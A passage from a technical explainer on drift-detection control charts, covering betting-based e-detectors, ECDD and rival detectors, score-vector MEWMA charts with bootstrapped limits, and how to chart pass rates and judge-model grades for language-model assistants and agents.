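If the bettor starts with 1 unit and never adds any, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 while nothing has changed is at most 1 in 20. Suppose many bettors do this, each stopping on reaching 20. The bets are fair, so their average final wealth can't exceed 1, but it would if more than 1 in 20 of them reached 20. This result, Ville's inequality, bounds the chance of a false alarm however long monitoring lasts.

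A single bettor is a poor monitor because the wealth shrinks on ordinary days. After 100 of them it would typically take more than three months of decline just to get back to 1. The remedy is to start a new bettor with a fresh unit every day and add up all their money:

W_t = (1 + W_(t−1)) × m_t

where m_t is the day's multiplier. If nothing has changed, the total after t days is at most t on average, because that is how much money has gone in. A monitor that signals when the total reaches 500 must therefore run for at least 500 days on average before a false alarm. Statisticians call a process with this property an e-detector.

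The first guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the second sets a minimum for ARL0. An EWMA chart provides neither guarantee. It is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, and its ARL0 is a value calculated for one assumed distribution, not a minimum that holds for many.

With the stronger guarantee, detection takes longer the later a drop occurs. Suppose the team divides one unit among bettors who start on different days, giving the bettor who starts on day j a stake of 1/(j(j+1)). At a false-alarm limit of 5%, this monitor detects a fall to 88.5% in a little over a week if it happens on day 1, but in about a month if it happens on day 1,000. That delay may be acceptable for a trial with a fixed end, or where a false alarm would cause an irreversible decision. For a service that runs indefinitely, a minimum ARL0 is usually more useful.

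Guaranteeing that minimum delays detection only slightly when the team knows what decline to bet on. With a threshold of 500, the assistant's monitor has an actual ARL0 of about 900, because the wealth usually jumps well past 500 on the day it crosses. Lowering the threshold to about 280 would bring ARL0 down to 500 but detect the fall to 88.5% only about a day sooner.

These bets don't require a normal distribution or an estimate of the spread, but the chance of failure must stay at or below 10% regardless of earlier results. A difficult week violates this condition, so correlated results can cause false alarms in a betting test, as they do on an EWMA chart. An error in the baseline pass rate also makes the bets unfair.

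Conformal test martingales don't need a known baseline distribution. They score how unusual each new item is and rank that score among those of earlier items. If all the items come from the same distribution in random order, every rank is equally likely, so a bettor can't profit on average by betting that high or low ranks will be more common.

### Betting on what has changed

All of these methods need a measure to monitor, and choosing one is difficult when the data are free text or images. A clinic's note-writing software could become wordier, omit medications or start adding irrelevant history, and a chart that tracks only one of these changes would miss the others. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a monitor that learns what to measure as the data arrive.

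At each step, the monitor estimates from past items when a change may have occurred and trains a classifier to distinguish the items before that point from those after it. It scores the next item with this classifier and subtracts the average score of a fixed calibration set collected before monitoring. The wealth multiplier is 1 plus half this difference. Because the classifier is trained only on past items, the monitor can look for a different kind of change at each step without making the bets unfair.

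The bets are only approximately fair, since the calibration average is an estimate. Zhou and colleagues prove that ARL0 reaches the chosen minimum as the calibration set grows. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 calibration items, ARL0 was above the minimum in nearly every setting, but it fell short with 10 items and a minimum of 10,000. Their experiments used 30 items. The simulation results are averages, so they don't guarantee that ARL0 will meet the minimum for any single set of 30, and an EWMA baseline has the same problem.

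They tested three main versions. The first trains its classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or image. The second uses a language model to propose yes/no questions whose answers seem to have changed, and the third averages the wealth of the first two. They compared these versions with conformal martingales that monitored a fixed measure.

In restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The version with yes/no questions detected the change fastest, and was only slightly slower than a monitor given the direction of the change in advance. In photographs of seabirds, they raised the share with yellow bills from 17% to 64% and, in a separate test, the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The combined version was fastest in both. The last test used notes from rheumatology visits at the University of California,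 San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after an update to the software that drafted them. The embedding and combined versions were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes.

The adaptive monitors generally beat the fixed ones at the same false-alarm setting, but Zhou and colleagues did not test an EWMA chart. Their fixed monitors were also weaker than what a team that knows what to measure could build. Even the one designed for ambiance was slow, because the written description of the change gave a poor direction in the embedding space. A team could have asked a language model whether each review mentioned ambiance and charted the answers. The rise from 52% to 88% is a shift of about 0.72 standard deviations for a single review, which an EWMA chart with λ = 0.1 and an ARL0 of 500 would detect in about 17 reviews. But the team would have had to think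 of the question in advance and know the baseline rate.

The adaptive monitor is also much more expensive to run than an EWMA chart. With a small language model, the question-proposing version cost a median of $2.26 for a stream of up to 350 reviews and $13.59 for up to 250 clinical notes. It applies each proposed question to all past items, so the cost per item grows as the stream gets longer. The language model that answers the questions must stay the same, because changes to it can set off the alarm.

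An alarm from such a monitor may signal an improvement. Many of the rheumatologists said that the update had improved their notes, and one of the monitor's proposed questions also revealed an improvement, with the share of drafts containing unnecessary non-clinical information falling from 93% to 60%. An EWMA chart of a quality score would have shown the direction of the change directly. A team that can't list every possible fault in advance could reasonably run the EWMA chart on the scores it already has and use the adaptive monitor to find new questions worth charting.

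## Charting a predictive model's errors and fit

A team that runs a classifier usually knows to measure whether each prediction was right. For example, when a fraud detector flags a payment, an investigator later establishes whether it was fraudulent, and the team records 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error. The average of these results is the error rate, and an EWMA of them tracks it over time. Many classifiers also attach a probability to each prediction. Comparing these probabilities with the actual outcomes shows how well the model still fits, and can reveal changes that don't affect the error rate.

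### An EWMA of single errors

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* presents ECDD (EWMA for concept drift detection), a method for classifiers that learn from a stream of cases. It uses only a record of whether each prediction was right or wrong, so it works with any kind of classifier.

ECDD keeps two estimates of the error rate. The baseline p_t is the plain average of all results since the last reset, and z_t is an EWMA with λ = 0.2. If x_t is the result of case t, the baseline changes by the rule

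p_t = p_(t−1) + (x_t − p_(t−1))/t

After 200 cases, the EWMA moves a fifth of the way towards a new result, while the baseline moves only a two-hundredth of the way. A jump in the error rate therefore opens a gap between the EWMA and the baseline. ECDD has no lower limit and signals only when z_t exceeds p_t + L_tσ_z, where σ_z is the exact standard deviation of the EWMA, calculated as before with √(p_t(1−p_t)) as the standard deviation of a single result.

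The limit multiplier L_t changes with the baseline because single results are far from normally distributed, and how far depends on the error rate. When errors are rare, each one makes the EWMA jump by many standard deviations. Ross and colleagues used simulation to find the L needed at a range of error rates for each of three ARL0 values, then fitted a polynomial to each set of results. During monitoring, the program calculates L_t from the polynomial and the current baseline almost instantly.

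ECDD also has a warning level halfway to the control limit. When the EWMA passes the warning level, the program starts storing cases. If the EWMA falls back below that level, the program discards them. If the EWMA crosses the control limit, the program resets the classifier and retrains it on the stored cases, most of which probably came after the change.

The table shows a classifier that made 20 errors in its first 200 cases and then made three more in a row. The EWMA starts at 0.1, and L_t comes from the polynomial for an ARL0 of 400 cases.

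| Case | Baseline error rate | EWMA | Warning level | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 201 (error) | 0.104 | 0.280 | 0.275 | 0.445 |
| 202 (error) | 0.109 | 0.424 | 0.281 | 0.453 |
| 203 (error) | 0.113 | 0.539 | 0.287 | 0.461 |

The first error triggers a warning, and the third triggers a reset. With λ = 0.2 per case, the results in the average have a weighted mean age of only four cases, so the EWMA reacts to short clusters of errors.

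That makes sense when an alarm leads to an automatic reset, but not when it leads to an investigation. For the customer-service assistant with 400 graded conversations a day, an ARL0 of 400 cases would mean one false alarm a day on average. To match the memory of the daily chart with λ = 0.2, a chart of single conversations needs a weight of about 0.00056, since 0.99944 multiplied by itself 400 times is 0.8. An ARL0 of 500 days is 200,000 cases. An EWMA with a weight this small averages thousands of results, which also brings its distribution much closer to normal.

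### Mistakes in the published formulas

Anyone who implements ECDD should simulate the control limits again. At an error rate of 0.1, the three published polynomials give an L of 2.15 for an ARL0 of 100, 3.36 for 400 and 1.91 for 1,000. A higher ARL0 means fewer false alarms, which requires wider limits, so the value of 1.91 can't be right.

The polynomial for an ARL0 of 100 also fails at higher error rates. At a rate of 0.3, it gives an L of 0.84. An approximately normal EWMA would exceed this limit about a fifth of the time, so false alarms would occur every few cases instead of every hundred.

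In a separate mistake, the paper's pseudo-code omits the square root from the standard deviation of a single result, setting it to p_t(1−p_t). At an error rate of 0.1, this gives 0.09 instead of 0.3, and the limit falls from about 0.44 to 0.20. Since one error adds 0.2 to the EWMA, nearly every error would set off an alarm. The formula for σ_z in the paper's main text is correct.

The simulation method described earlier can find new limits if it uses random zeros and ones at a range of error rates and includes the moving baseline. With λ = 0.2, ARL0 changes in jumps as L rises, because the average depends mainly on a few recent results, which can combine in only a few ways. The program may have to use the L that gives the nearest ARL0 above the target.

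### How ECDD performed

Ross and colleagues tested ECDD on two kinds of artificial stream in which the two classes swap places halfway through. In SINE, the classes lie on either side of a sine curve, while GAUSS has two overlapping clouds of points. The streams contained 100 or 400 cases, and the researchers generated 10,000 of each type. They measured the classifier's accuracy over the whole stream. Early detection raises this accuracy, while false alarms lower it because each one discards useful training data.

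On SINE streams of 400 cases, a linear classifier had an accuracy of 0.52 without drift detection and 0.90 with ECDD. A swap of classes is easy to detect, however, because a 10% error rate jumps to 90%, and three errors in a row follow almost at once.

The best ARL0 depended on when the change came. On GAUSS streams with a change after 50 cases, accuracy was 0.63 with an ARL0 of 100 and 0.59 with an ARL0 of 600. On SINE streams with a change after 200 cases, accuracy was slightly higher with the longer ARL0, at 0.90 against 0.89. The paper gives no polynomial for an ARL0 of 600, although it says the limits came from the published table.

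A sequential likelihood-ratio test and Paired Classifier, which compares the main classifier with one trained only on recent cases, had similar accuracy to ECDD. ECDD's main advantage over them is that its user can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. The same Paired Classifier settings gave an ARL0 of 600 on SINE but only 285 on GAUSS.

Paired Classifier did better than ECDD when the change was gradual. In this test, the chance that a case had its label swapped rose steadily from 0 to 1 between cases 200 and 300. On SINE with a nearest-neighbour classifier, accuracy was 0.87 for Paired Classifier and 0.82 for ECDD. The gap was 0.01 in the other three comparisons.

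ECDD's most impressive result on real data comes from the New South Wales electricity market, where the task was to predict whether the price in each of 45,312 half-hour periods was above its average over the previous 24 hours. ECDD raised the accuracy of the linear classifier from 0.70 to 0.86 and that of the nearest-neighbour classifier from 0.73 to 0.88. The two rival detectors reached the same figures with their best settings.

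These gains are weak evidence that ECDD found real changes. A price that is above its daily average at 10:00 is usually still above it at 10:30, so neighbouring cases tend to share a label. A classifier that has just been reset and trained on only the latest cases can do well by repeating their label, even if nothing has changed. Accuracy was highest with an ARL0 of 100, or about one false alarm every two days, and dropped by 0.01 when ARL0 rose to 1,000. Ross and colleagues took this as a sign that changes were frequent, but the same pattern would appear if frequent resets improved accuracy without any real change. A forecaster that always repeats the last label would have been a useful comparison.

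### DDM, ADWIN and a 2026 comparison

The drift detection method (DDM) is one of two older detectors commonly used as alternatives to ECDD. It tracks the error rate over all cases since the last reset, along with its standard error, and records both values when their sum is lowest. It gives a warning when the current sum exceeds the recorded error rate by two recorded standard errors, and signals drift at three.

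Because DDM gives every case equal weight, it becomes slower to detect drift the longer a model runs well. When the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, DDM's expected sum crosses the drift level after about 700 cases if the rise follows 1,000 cases at 10%, about 1,400 if it follows 10,000, and about 4,000 if it follows 100,000. The expected path of an EWMA with λ = 0.001 and L = 3 crosses its limit after about 515 cases, however long the model has run, provided the chart's baseline stays fixed.

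ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results and splits it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN signals drift and drops the older part. The threshold comes from a probability bound that holds for any distribution, so ADWIN needs no baseline error rate, but the bound also makes it less sensitive to small changes. With 1,000 cases in each part and a typical confidence setting of 0.002, the error rates must differ by about 9 percentage points for ADWIN to signal drift.

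Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, compared 15 methods, including ECDD, ADWIN and two descendants of DDM, but not DDM. Of the two descendants, RDDM discards old cases to avoid the slowdown, and EDDM tracks the number of cases between errors. Six of the eight datasets were artificial streams of 40,000 cases with three changes each. The others were the electricity data and a record of network traffic with intrusions. After each detection, the classifier retrained on recent cases, and the researchers measured its AUC.

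The table gives their averages for a decision tree that learns incrementally. The last column is the plain mean of the eight results.

| Method | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Real data | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECDD | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| EDDM | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| RDDM | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| FTDD (Fisher's exact test) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
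| ADWIN | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Khan and Sadaoui name ECDD and EDDM as the best control-chart methods, with an overall score of about 0.69. But their results average 0.65 for each, slightly below FTDD's average, so the evaluation doesn't support a ranking among the single detectors.

The study gives even less evidence about which detector to use for an alarm. It reports neither detection delays nor false alarms. On most of the artificial streams, the classifiers paired with ECDD or ADWIN had an AUC close to 0.5, little better than guessing. The adaptive random forest, which combines many trees and replaces weak ones, scored above 0.95 on the same streams, so the task was learnable and the poor scores more likely came from retraining on a window of 50 cases. The real-data figures are also questionable, because FTDD and an unrelated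 detector have identical results on both datasets with both classifiers.

### Labels that arrive late

A chart of errors cannot show a change until the right answers for the first affected predictions arrive, so the whole labelling delay adds to the detection delay. A bank, for example, waits months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Most studies of drift detection assume there is no such delay.

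If the assistant's grades arrived 30 days late, a fall of one standard deviation would take 40.5 days to detect on average instead of 10.5. Tuning the weight could shorten this by only a fraction of a day. The delay does more harm when the decline is steady, because performance keeps falling during the wait. With a loss of 0.1 percentage points a day, the expected EWMA would cross its limit on day 49 instead of day 19, when the true pass rate would have fallen 4.9 points instead of 1.9. Grading a small sample quickly may therefore be more useful than grading everything a month later.

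Labels can also arrive at different speeds for good and bad outcomes. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2022) studied 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company. The model predicted whether a customer would default within nine months of opening an account. Customers who defaulted entered the data on the day they defaulted, but the others entered only after the full nine months.

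Labeling defaults as soon as they occur, while waiting nine months to label good outcomes, gives an early warning but can also create a false signal. Suppose a lender opens 100 accounts a day, of which 2 default. In a steady state, each day's new labels contain 2 defaults and 98 good outcomes. If the lender starts to open 200 accounts a day, defaults among the new customers begin to appear within months, but the extra good outcomes do not appear until nine months after the increase. Just before then, a day's labels contain almost 4 defaults and still 98 good outcomes, so the default rate appears to have nearly doubled. The lender can avoid this by labeling every customer at nine months, but it then loses the early warning.

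### Choosing which cases to label

When labels are expensive, the team must choose which predictions to check. A random sample is the safest choice for estimating the overall error rate but, like the pooled chart of 50 products, it is slow to reveal a fault in a small group. For example, suppose a model has a 10% error rate and the team labels 100 randomly chosen predictions a day. If the error rate rises to 40% for 5% of cases, the overall rate rises by 1.5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation of the daily rate. According to Lucas and Saccucci's tables, even the best EWMA design with an ARL0 of 500 takes 28.7 days on average to detect that rise.

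Now suppose the team divides the cases into 20 groups of equal size, labels 5 from each every day, and charts each group separately. If the fault falls within one group, that group's error rate rises by 30 percentage points, or 2.2 standard deviations of its daily value. Its chart would detect the rise in about a week, even with limits widened to account for the 20 charts and the uneven distribution of such small samples. The advantage disappears if the fault is spread across the groups.

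The sampling framework of Pyeon and colleagues adapts to the labels collected so far, dividing a limited budget between exploring the range of inputs and sampling more closely where the model's errors have been large. Their chart of the largest absolute errors suits this framework because accurate predictions elsewhere don't hide a fault in a small region.

Adaptive sampling biases an unweighted error rate. Suppose one group makes up 5% of cases and normally has a 20% error rate, compared with 10% for the rest. If the team moves half of its labels to that group, the error rate among labelled cases rises to 15%, although the true overall rate is still 10.5%. An ordinary chart would show this change in sampling as a decline in performance. The team can correct this by weighting each result by its group's share of all cases divided by its group's share of the labels. The weights are 0.1 for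 the small group and 1.9 for the rest. The corrected rate is unbiased, but its daily standard deviation is about 4 points instead of 3, so the chart of the overall rate detects drift more slowly.

### Changes that leave the error rate flat

Ross and colleagues argue that concept drift rarely occurs without changing the error rate, and that detecting drift is unimportant when the error rate stays the same. Zhang and colleagues disagree because updating the model after such drift can still make its predictions more accurate. The disagreement matters most when people use a model's probabilities directly, for example to set a price or plan staffing.

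Suppose the company has a small model that predicts whether a customer will need a human agent. Its only input is x, which is +1 for new customers and −1 for returning ones, and half of all customers are new. The model is a logistic regression with two parameters, an intercept a and a slope b:

π(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

With a = 0 and b = 1.386, the model gives "human" a probability of 0.8 for new customers and 0.2 for returning ones, and both probabilities are correct at first. It predicts "human" for new customers and "no human" for returning ones, so it is wrong 20% of the time for each group.

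Then the true probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.3. The model is now wrong for 10% of new customers and 30% of returning ones. Its overall error rate is still 20%, so a chart of errors stays at its centre line. But 60% of customers now need a human agent, while the model predicts 50%.

In this case, an updated model would give better probabilities but make the same yes-or-no predictions. The error rate can also stay constant after a change even when updating the model would improve accuracy. If the probabilities had risen from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.95 and 0.55, the old model's error rate would have stayed at 30%, while an updated model would have achieved 25% by predicting "human" for everyone.

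### Score vectors

Zhang and colleagues detect such changes by charting the score vector of each case. This is the gradient of the case's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred, and the gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would alter it. For the logistic model, with y = 1 if the customer needed a human and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood is

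y log π + (1−y) log(1−π)

and its derivatives with respect to a and b are

s = ( y − π, (y − π)x )

The first component is the outcome minus the predicted probability. A new customer who needs a human gives s = (0.2, 0.2), and one who doesn't gives (−0.8, −0.8). If the true probability is 0.8, each component averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0 for new customers.

The same holds for any model fitted by maximum likelihood, because fitting stops where the average gradient over the training data is zero. As long as new cases follow the same relation, their scores average close to zero. If the relation changes, other parameter values generally fit better, and the average gradient points towards them. In the example, outcomes exceed predictions by 0.1 in both groups after the change, so the first component of the score averages 0.1. The second averages zero because the +0.1 from new customers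 and the −0.1 from returning customers cancel.

The theory guarantees a shift in the mean score only for small parameter changes and under certain conditions on the model, but large changes will usually shift it too. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a change that did not alter the expected error rate, and their chart detected it while an error chart could not.

### One chart for several scores

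A multivariate EWMA, or MEWMA, smooths each component of the score by the usual rule. The smoothed components form a vector z_t, and the chart needs a single number for how far this vector is from its baseline mean s̄. The usual choice is the T² distance:

T² = (z_t − s̄)ᵀ Σ_z⁻¹ (z_t − s̄)

where Σ_z is the covariance matrix of z_t. If the components are uncorrelated, T² is the sum of their squared distances from baseline, each measured in its own standard deviations. The inverse matrix also allows for correlation, so two components that normally rise together count for less when they do so. Zhang and colleagues use the covariance of the individual scores instead of that of their EWMA, which multiplies every T² and the limit by the same constant in the long run.

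In the example, each component has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 before the change, and the two are uncorrelated. With λ = 0.005, the EWMA of each component has a variance of 0.16 × 0.005/1.995 = 0.000401, or a standard deviation of 0.020. An average of this many scores is nearly normal, so T² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. When nothing has changed, T² averages 2 and exceeds 13.8 with probability 0.001.

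After k cases under the new probabilities, the expected first component is 0.1 × (1 − 0.995^k), and the expected second component remains zero. The first component's expected value is 0.039 after 100 cases and 0.063 after 200, and T² computed from these expected values is 3.9 and 10. T² computed this way crosses the limit after about 270 cases, but chance variation usually pushes the observed T² over the limit sooner.

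The limit corresponds to a false-alarm probability of 0.001 at each point, but this doesn't give an ARL0 of 1,000. The weight is so small that consecutive values of T² are almost the same, so false signals come in long clusters with longer gaps between them. A team that wants a particular ARL0 has to estimate it by simulation.

T² has no direction, so it can't distinguish a decline from an improvement. To find out what has changed, the team can multiply the score by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix and chart each component separately. The multiplication converts the average score into an approximate change in the parameters. In the example, the Fisher information matrix is 0.16 times the identity, so an average score of (0.1, 0) corresponds to a change of 0.625 in the intercept and none in the slope. The exact changes are 0.675 and 0.136.

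The conversion matters more when inputs are correlated or not centred on zero. If x were 1 for new customers and 0 for returning ones, the average score would be (0.1, 0.05), and the slope would seem to have changed too. Multiplying by the inverse matrix again puts the whole change in the intercept.

A chart of scores needs labels, so it has the same delays as a chart of errors. It also needs a model whose likelihood has a gradient, which rules out random forests and similar tree-based methods. A change in the inputs alone can cause false alarms by making the scores more variable, which inflates T². Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the individual charts next to the combined one.

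When a model has more parameters than training cases, the covariance matrix has no inverse. One remedy is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, and another is to chart only the parameters of a neural network's last layer. The chart still becomes less sensitive as the number of parameters grows. With 33 parameters, T² averages 33 in control and its limit is about 64. A change in only one parameter must then be about 1.6 times as large as with two parameters to raise the average T² to the limit.

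### The credit-card example

Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the credit-card data from 2003 to 2005. They used 2006 as the baseline period and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008, as the US subprime mortgage crisis unfolded. They set the EWMA weight to λ = 0.001 per customer, which gave the chart a memory of about a week. Since only 1.8% of customers defaulted, they counted each default 7.5 times.

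For the logistic regression, the score chart signalled consistently from March 2007, while an EWMA of classification errors did so only from about January 2008. The neural network gave very similar results. The customers whose data produced the March signal had opened their accounts up to nine months earlier, so part of the change may date from mid-2006.

The individual charts suggest why the error rate was slow to react. The converted intercept rose throughout, which means customers with the same characteristics became more likely to default. The effect of an older credit score also weakened. The unconverted first component, which compares actual with predicted defaults, showed no clear upward trend, so a lender that compared only those two totals would probably have missed the change.

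The converted intercept had been above zero since about June 2006. Runs on one side of the centre are normal on an EWMA chart, but this one lasted for months on a chart with a memory of about a week, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. The run also means the baseline year already contained drift, which probably made the limits too wide.

The ten-month advantage is large, but it comes from one crisis and one dataset. The error chart depended on a cut-off that turned probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. The researchers set it at 10.57% so that the model would be about equally accurate for defaulters and non-defaulters. With a different cut-off, the chart might have detected the change earlier or later.

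### Limits from the training data

To set the limit, Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to the first part of the data, ran the chart on the second, and took a high quantile of the resulting T² values. For a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the limit is the value that only one point in a thousand exceeds. Estimating this limit takes a lot of data because neighbouring T² values are so similar. A run of 1,000 consecutive values contains roughly as much information about the average T² as 10 independent ones when λ = 0.01.

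Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, avoid the split with a nested bootstrap, which lets the model train on all the data. The procedure has an outer and an inner loop:

1. Draw n cases at random with replacement from the n training cases, and refit the model to them. On average this leaves out 36.8% of the original cases.
2. Calculate the scores of the left-out cases under the refitted model. These stand in for future data.
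3. Draw many artificial streams from these scores, run the MEWMA on each, and record T² at every point.
4. Repeat all of this with new draws. The limit at each point is the value that a share α of all the recorded T² values exceed, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate.

Refitting the model accounts for the error in its estimated parameters, and the artificial streams account for chance variation in new cases. The limits also change over the first points, while the EWMA is still settling.

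Without a correction, the limits would be too wide. The left-out cases are a small pool whose average score differs from the true mean by chance, and this adds variation that real future data don't have. In the long run, the procedure overstates the variance of the EWMA by a factor of

k = [λ/(2−λ) + 3.72/n] / [λ/(2−λ) + 1/n]

The 1/n term comes from estimating the model, and the additional 2.72/n comes from the small pool (1/0.368 = 2.72). With 2,000 cases, k is 1.25 for λ = 0.01 and 2.36 for λ = 0.001, so the correction is essential for small weights. Wu and Apley divide the artificial EWMAs by √k before calculating T².

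The first test of the method used a linear model with 2,000 training cases and a target false-alarm rate of 0.001. Bootstrap limits kept the rate close to the target. Limits from split data gave a rate above 0.06, which is more than 60 false signals per 1,000 points instead of 1. In the second test, a neural network with four hidden layers predicted the energy of two masses connected by springs. It had 3,000 training cases, and the chart tracked only the 33 parameters of its last layer. Across 8,000 simulations, the bootstrap rate was close to or below 0.001, while the split-data rate was nearly 100 times the target when measurement noise was low.

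Splitting the data is adequate when there is plenty of it. According to Wu and Apley, a target of 0.001 generally requires at least 10,000 held-out cases, and the older limits are much more accurate with a target of 0.01. For a small network, the bootstrap took 3.2 minutes on one machine and 0.7 minutes when split into ten parallel jobs, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 minutes for the older method. A large model would need much more computation, because the procedure refits it 50 to 100 times.

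The bootstrap sets the false-alarm rate at each point rather than ARL0, which would take too long to simulate inside the nested loops. This rate is an average over possible training sets, so an individual chart's rate can be higher. The procedure also draws cases independently, so it doesn't reproduce correlation between neighbouring cases. The limits would probably be too narrow for a model whose cases arrive in related groups, such as the half-hourly electricity prices.

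## Charting language models and agents

A classifier's prediction is right or wrong, but a customer's question can have many acceptable answers. An AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software, can complete a task in many ways, so the team has to decide what to count. According to Zhou and colleagues, the most common practice is to score the system's outputs, often with a second language model, called a judge model, that grades the first one's answers. Once the team has one number a day, the EWMA calculation is the same as before. The hard parts are choosing a number that reflects the faults that matter and knowing how much it varies by chance.

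### Measures and their blind spots

| Measure | What it can miss |
| --- | --- |
| Pass rate on a fixed set of prompts | Faults on questions outside the set, or faults that arise only in long sessions or in the live service |
| Pass rate on a graded sample of live traffic | Rare faults, and errors that the grader can't recognise |
| Refusal rate | Wrong answers, and a rise in refusals of harmless requests that offsets a fall in refusals of harmful ones |
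| Tool-call failures | Calls that run without an error but do the wrong thing, such as refunding the wrong customer |
| Tasks completed | Poor work that passes the completion check |
| Policy violations per 1,000 actions | Violations that the detector doesn't recognise, and changes in the number of actions per task |

The completion check matters a great deal for coding agents. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, accepts a code change if it passes automated tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. It reported that the maintainers would not have merged many of the changes that passed the tests. They could reject a change because it didn't work, broke other code or was poorly written. If an agent's code became harder to maintain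 but still passed the tests, a chart of completed tasks would not show the decline.

The violation rate per action depends on how the agent divides up its work. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions per task and breaks a rule once in every 50 tasks, or once per 1,000 actions. If an update makes it take 40 smaller actions per task, the rate halves, although customers experience the same number of violations. The team can avoid this by charting violations per task. Rare events also make the chart noisy. At the original rate, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day averages 5 violations with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a rise to 7 a day is a shift of less than one standard deviation.

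Some measures need no judgement of quality, so the team can count them on all traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a 2026 paper on evaluating applications of language models, lists answers that the company's software can't read as a common symptom after a supplier updates its model. Agent logs provide other such measures. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. A chart of the ratio of reading to editing could reveal such a shift early, but not whether the work had become worse, since an agent that edits sooner may have become more efficient.

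### Repeating the same questions

Suppose the company also gives its assistant the same 400 test questions every day. At first, 340 of them always pass, 20 always fail, and 40 pass half the time. The average pass rate is 90%, as before, so the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 0.015. But the 360 questions with certain outcomes add no variation from day to day. The other 40 each have a variance of 0.25, so the standard deviation of the daily pass rate is

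√(40 × 0.25)/400 = 0.008

The binomial formula assumes that the team draws new questions each day, so it includes the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. For a fixed set, the variance is smaller by the amount that the questions' own pass probabilities p_i vary:

Var(x_t) = [p̄(1−p̄) − Var(p_i)]/n

Here p̄ is the average pass probability and n is the number of questions. In the example, p̄(1−p̄) is 0.09 and Var(p_i) is 0.065, so the variance is 0.025/400. A fresh sample each day would need 1,440 questions to be this precise.

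Limits from the binomial formula are almost twice as wide as they should be. If the pass rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, the expected EWMA with λ = 0.2 crosses the correct limit on day 4 but doesn't cross the binomial limit until day 20. Chance variation would usually produce a signal somewhat sooner, but a smaller fall might go undetected for a very long time.

As with live traffic, the remedy is to use the standard deviation of the baseline's daily pass rates. Running the set many times on one afternoon is a poor substitute, because some of the variation comes from the supplier's computers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that identical requests can get different results depending on which hardware handles them and which other requests the supplier processes at the same time. If these conditions affect many questions on the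 same day, the true standard deviation will be higher than 0.008.

A fixed set also lets the team see changes that cancel out in the pass rate. If an update breaks 20 of the questions that used to pass and fixes the 20 that used to fail, the pass rate stays at 90%. The team can detect this by saving one baseline run and counting how many questions have a different outcome each day. Normally about 20 of the 400 differ, all among the 40 uncertain questions. After the update, about 60 would differ.

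The low noise makes a fixed set good at detecting changes in the model, but it can't show how the assistant handles questions that customers have only recently started to ask. If the questions are public, a later model may also have seen them in training, which raises its score without making it more useful. A graded sample of live traffic avoids both problems but is noisier, so it is useful to chart both.

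### When a language model does the grading

Let a be the share of good answers that the judge passes and b the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is p, the judge passes a share a of the good answers and wrongly passes a share 1−b of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

p·a + (1−p)(1−b)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.80, a true rate of 90% appears as 87.5%, and a true rate of 88% appears as 86%. The 2-point fall appears as only 1.5 points because the observed rate changes by a + b − 1 = 0.75 points for each point of real change. The observed rate is also slightly noisier. With 400 judged answers a day, the rate shifts by 0.9 standard deviations instead of 1.33, so the average detection delay with λ = 0.2 rises from about 7 days to about 13.

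If the judge's error rates stay the same, the chart needs no correction for them, because the company calculates its baseline from the same judge's grades. The centre line of 87.5% already includes the errors.

A new version of the judge is more troublesome, because an improvement in the judge can look like a decline in the assistant. Suppose the new version catches 95% of bad answers instead of 80% and still passes 95% of good ones. If 90% of the assistant's answers are good both before and after the change, the observed pass rate falls from 87.5% to 86%. The old judge would show the same fall if the share of good answers dropped to 88%.

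Anchor items can distinguish the two. These are stored answers that people have already graded, and the judge scores them again at regular intervals. For example, the company could keep 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The old judge passes 95 of the good answers and 20 of the bad, while the new judge passes 95 and 5. Since the answers haven't changed, the judge must have. The company can then correct the observed rate:

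p = (observed rate − (1−b))/(a + b − 1) = (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.90

If the assistant had really declined, the anchor scores would have stayed the same. An EWMA chart of the anchor scores can also detect a gradual change in the judge. Before switching to a new judge, the team can grade the same few weeks of live answers with both the old and new judges and calculate a new centre line from the new judge's grades.

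### Judge errors that depend on the answer

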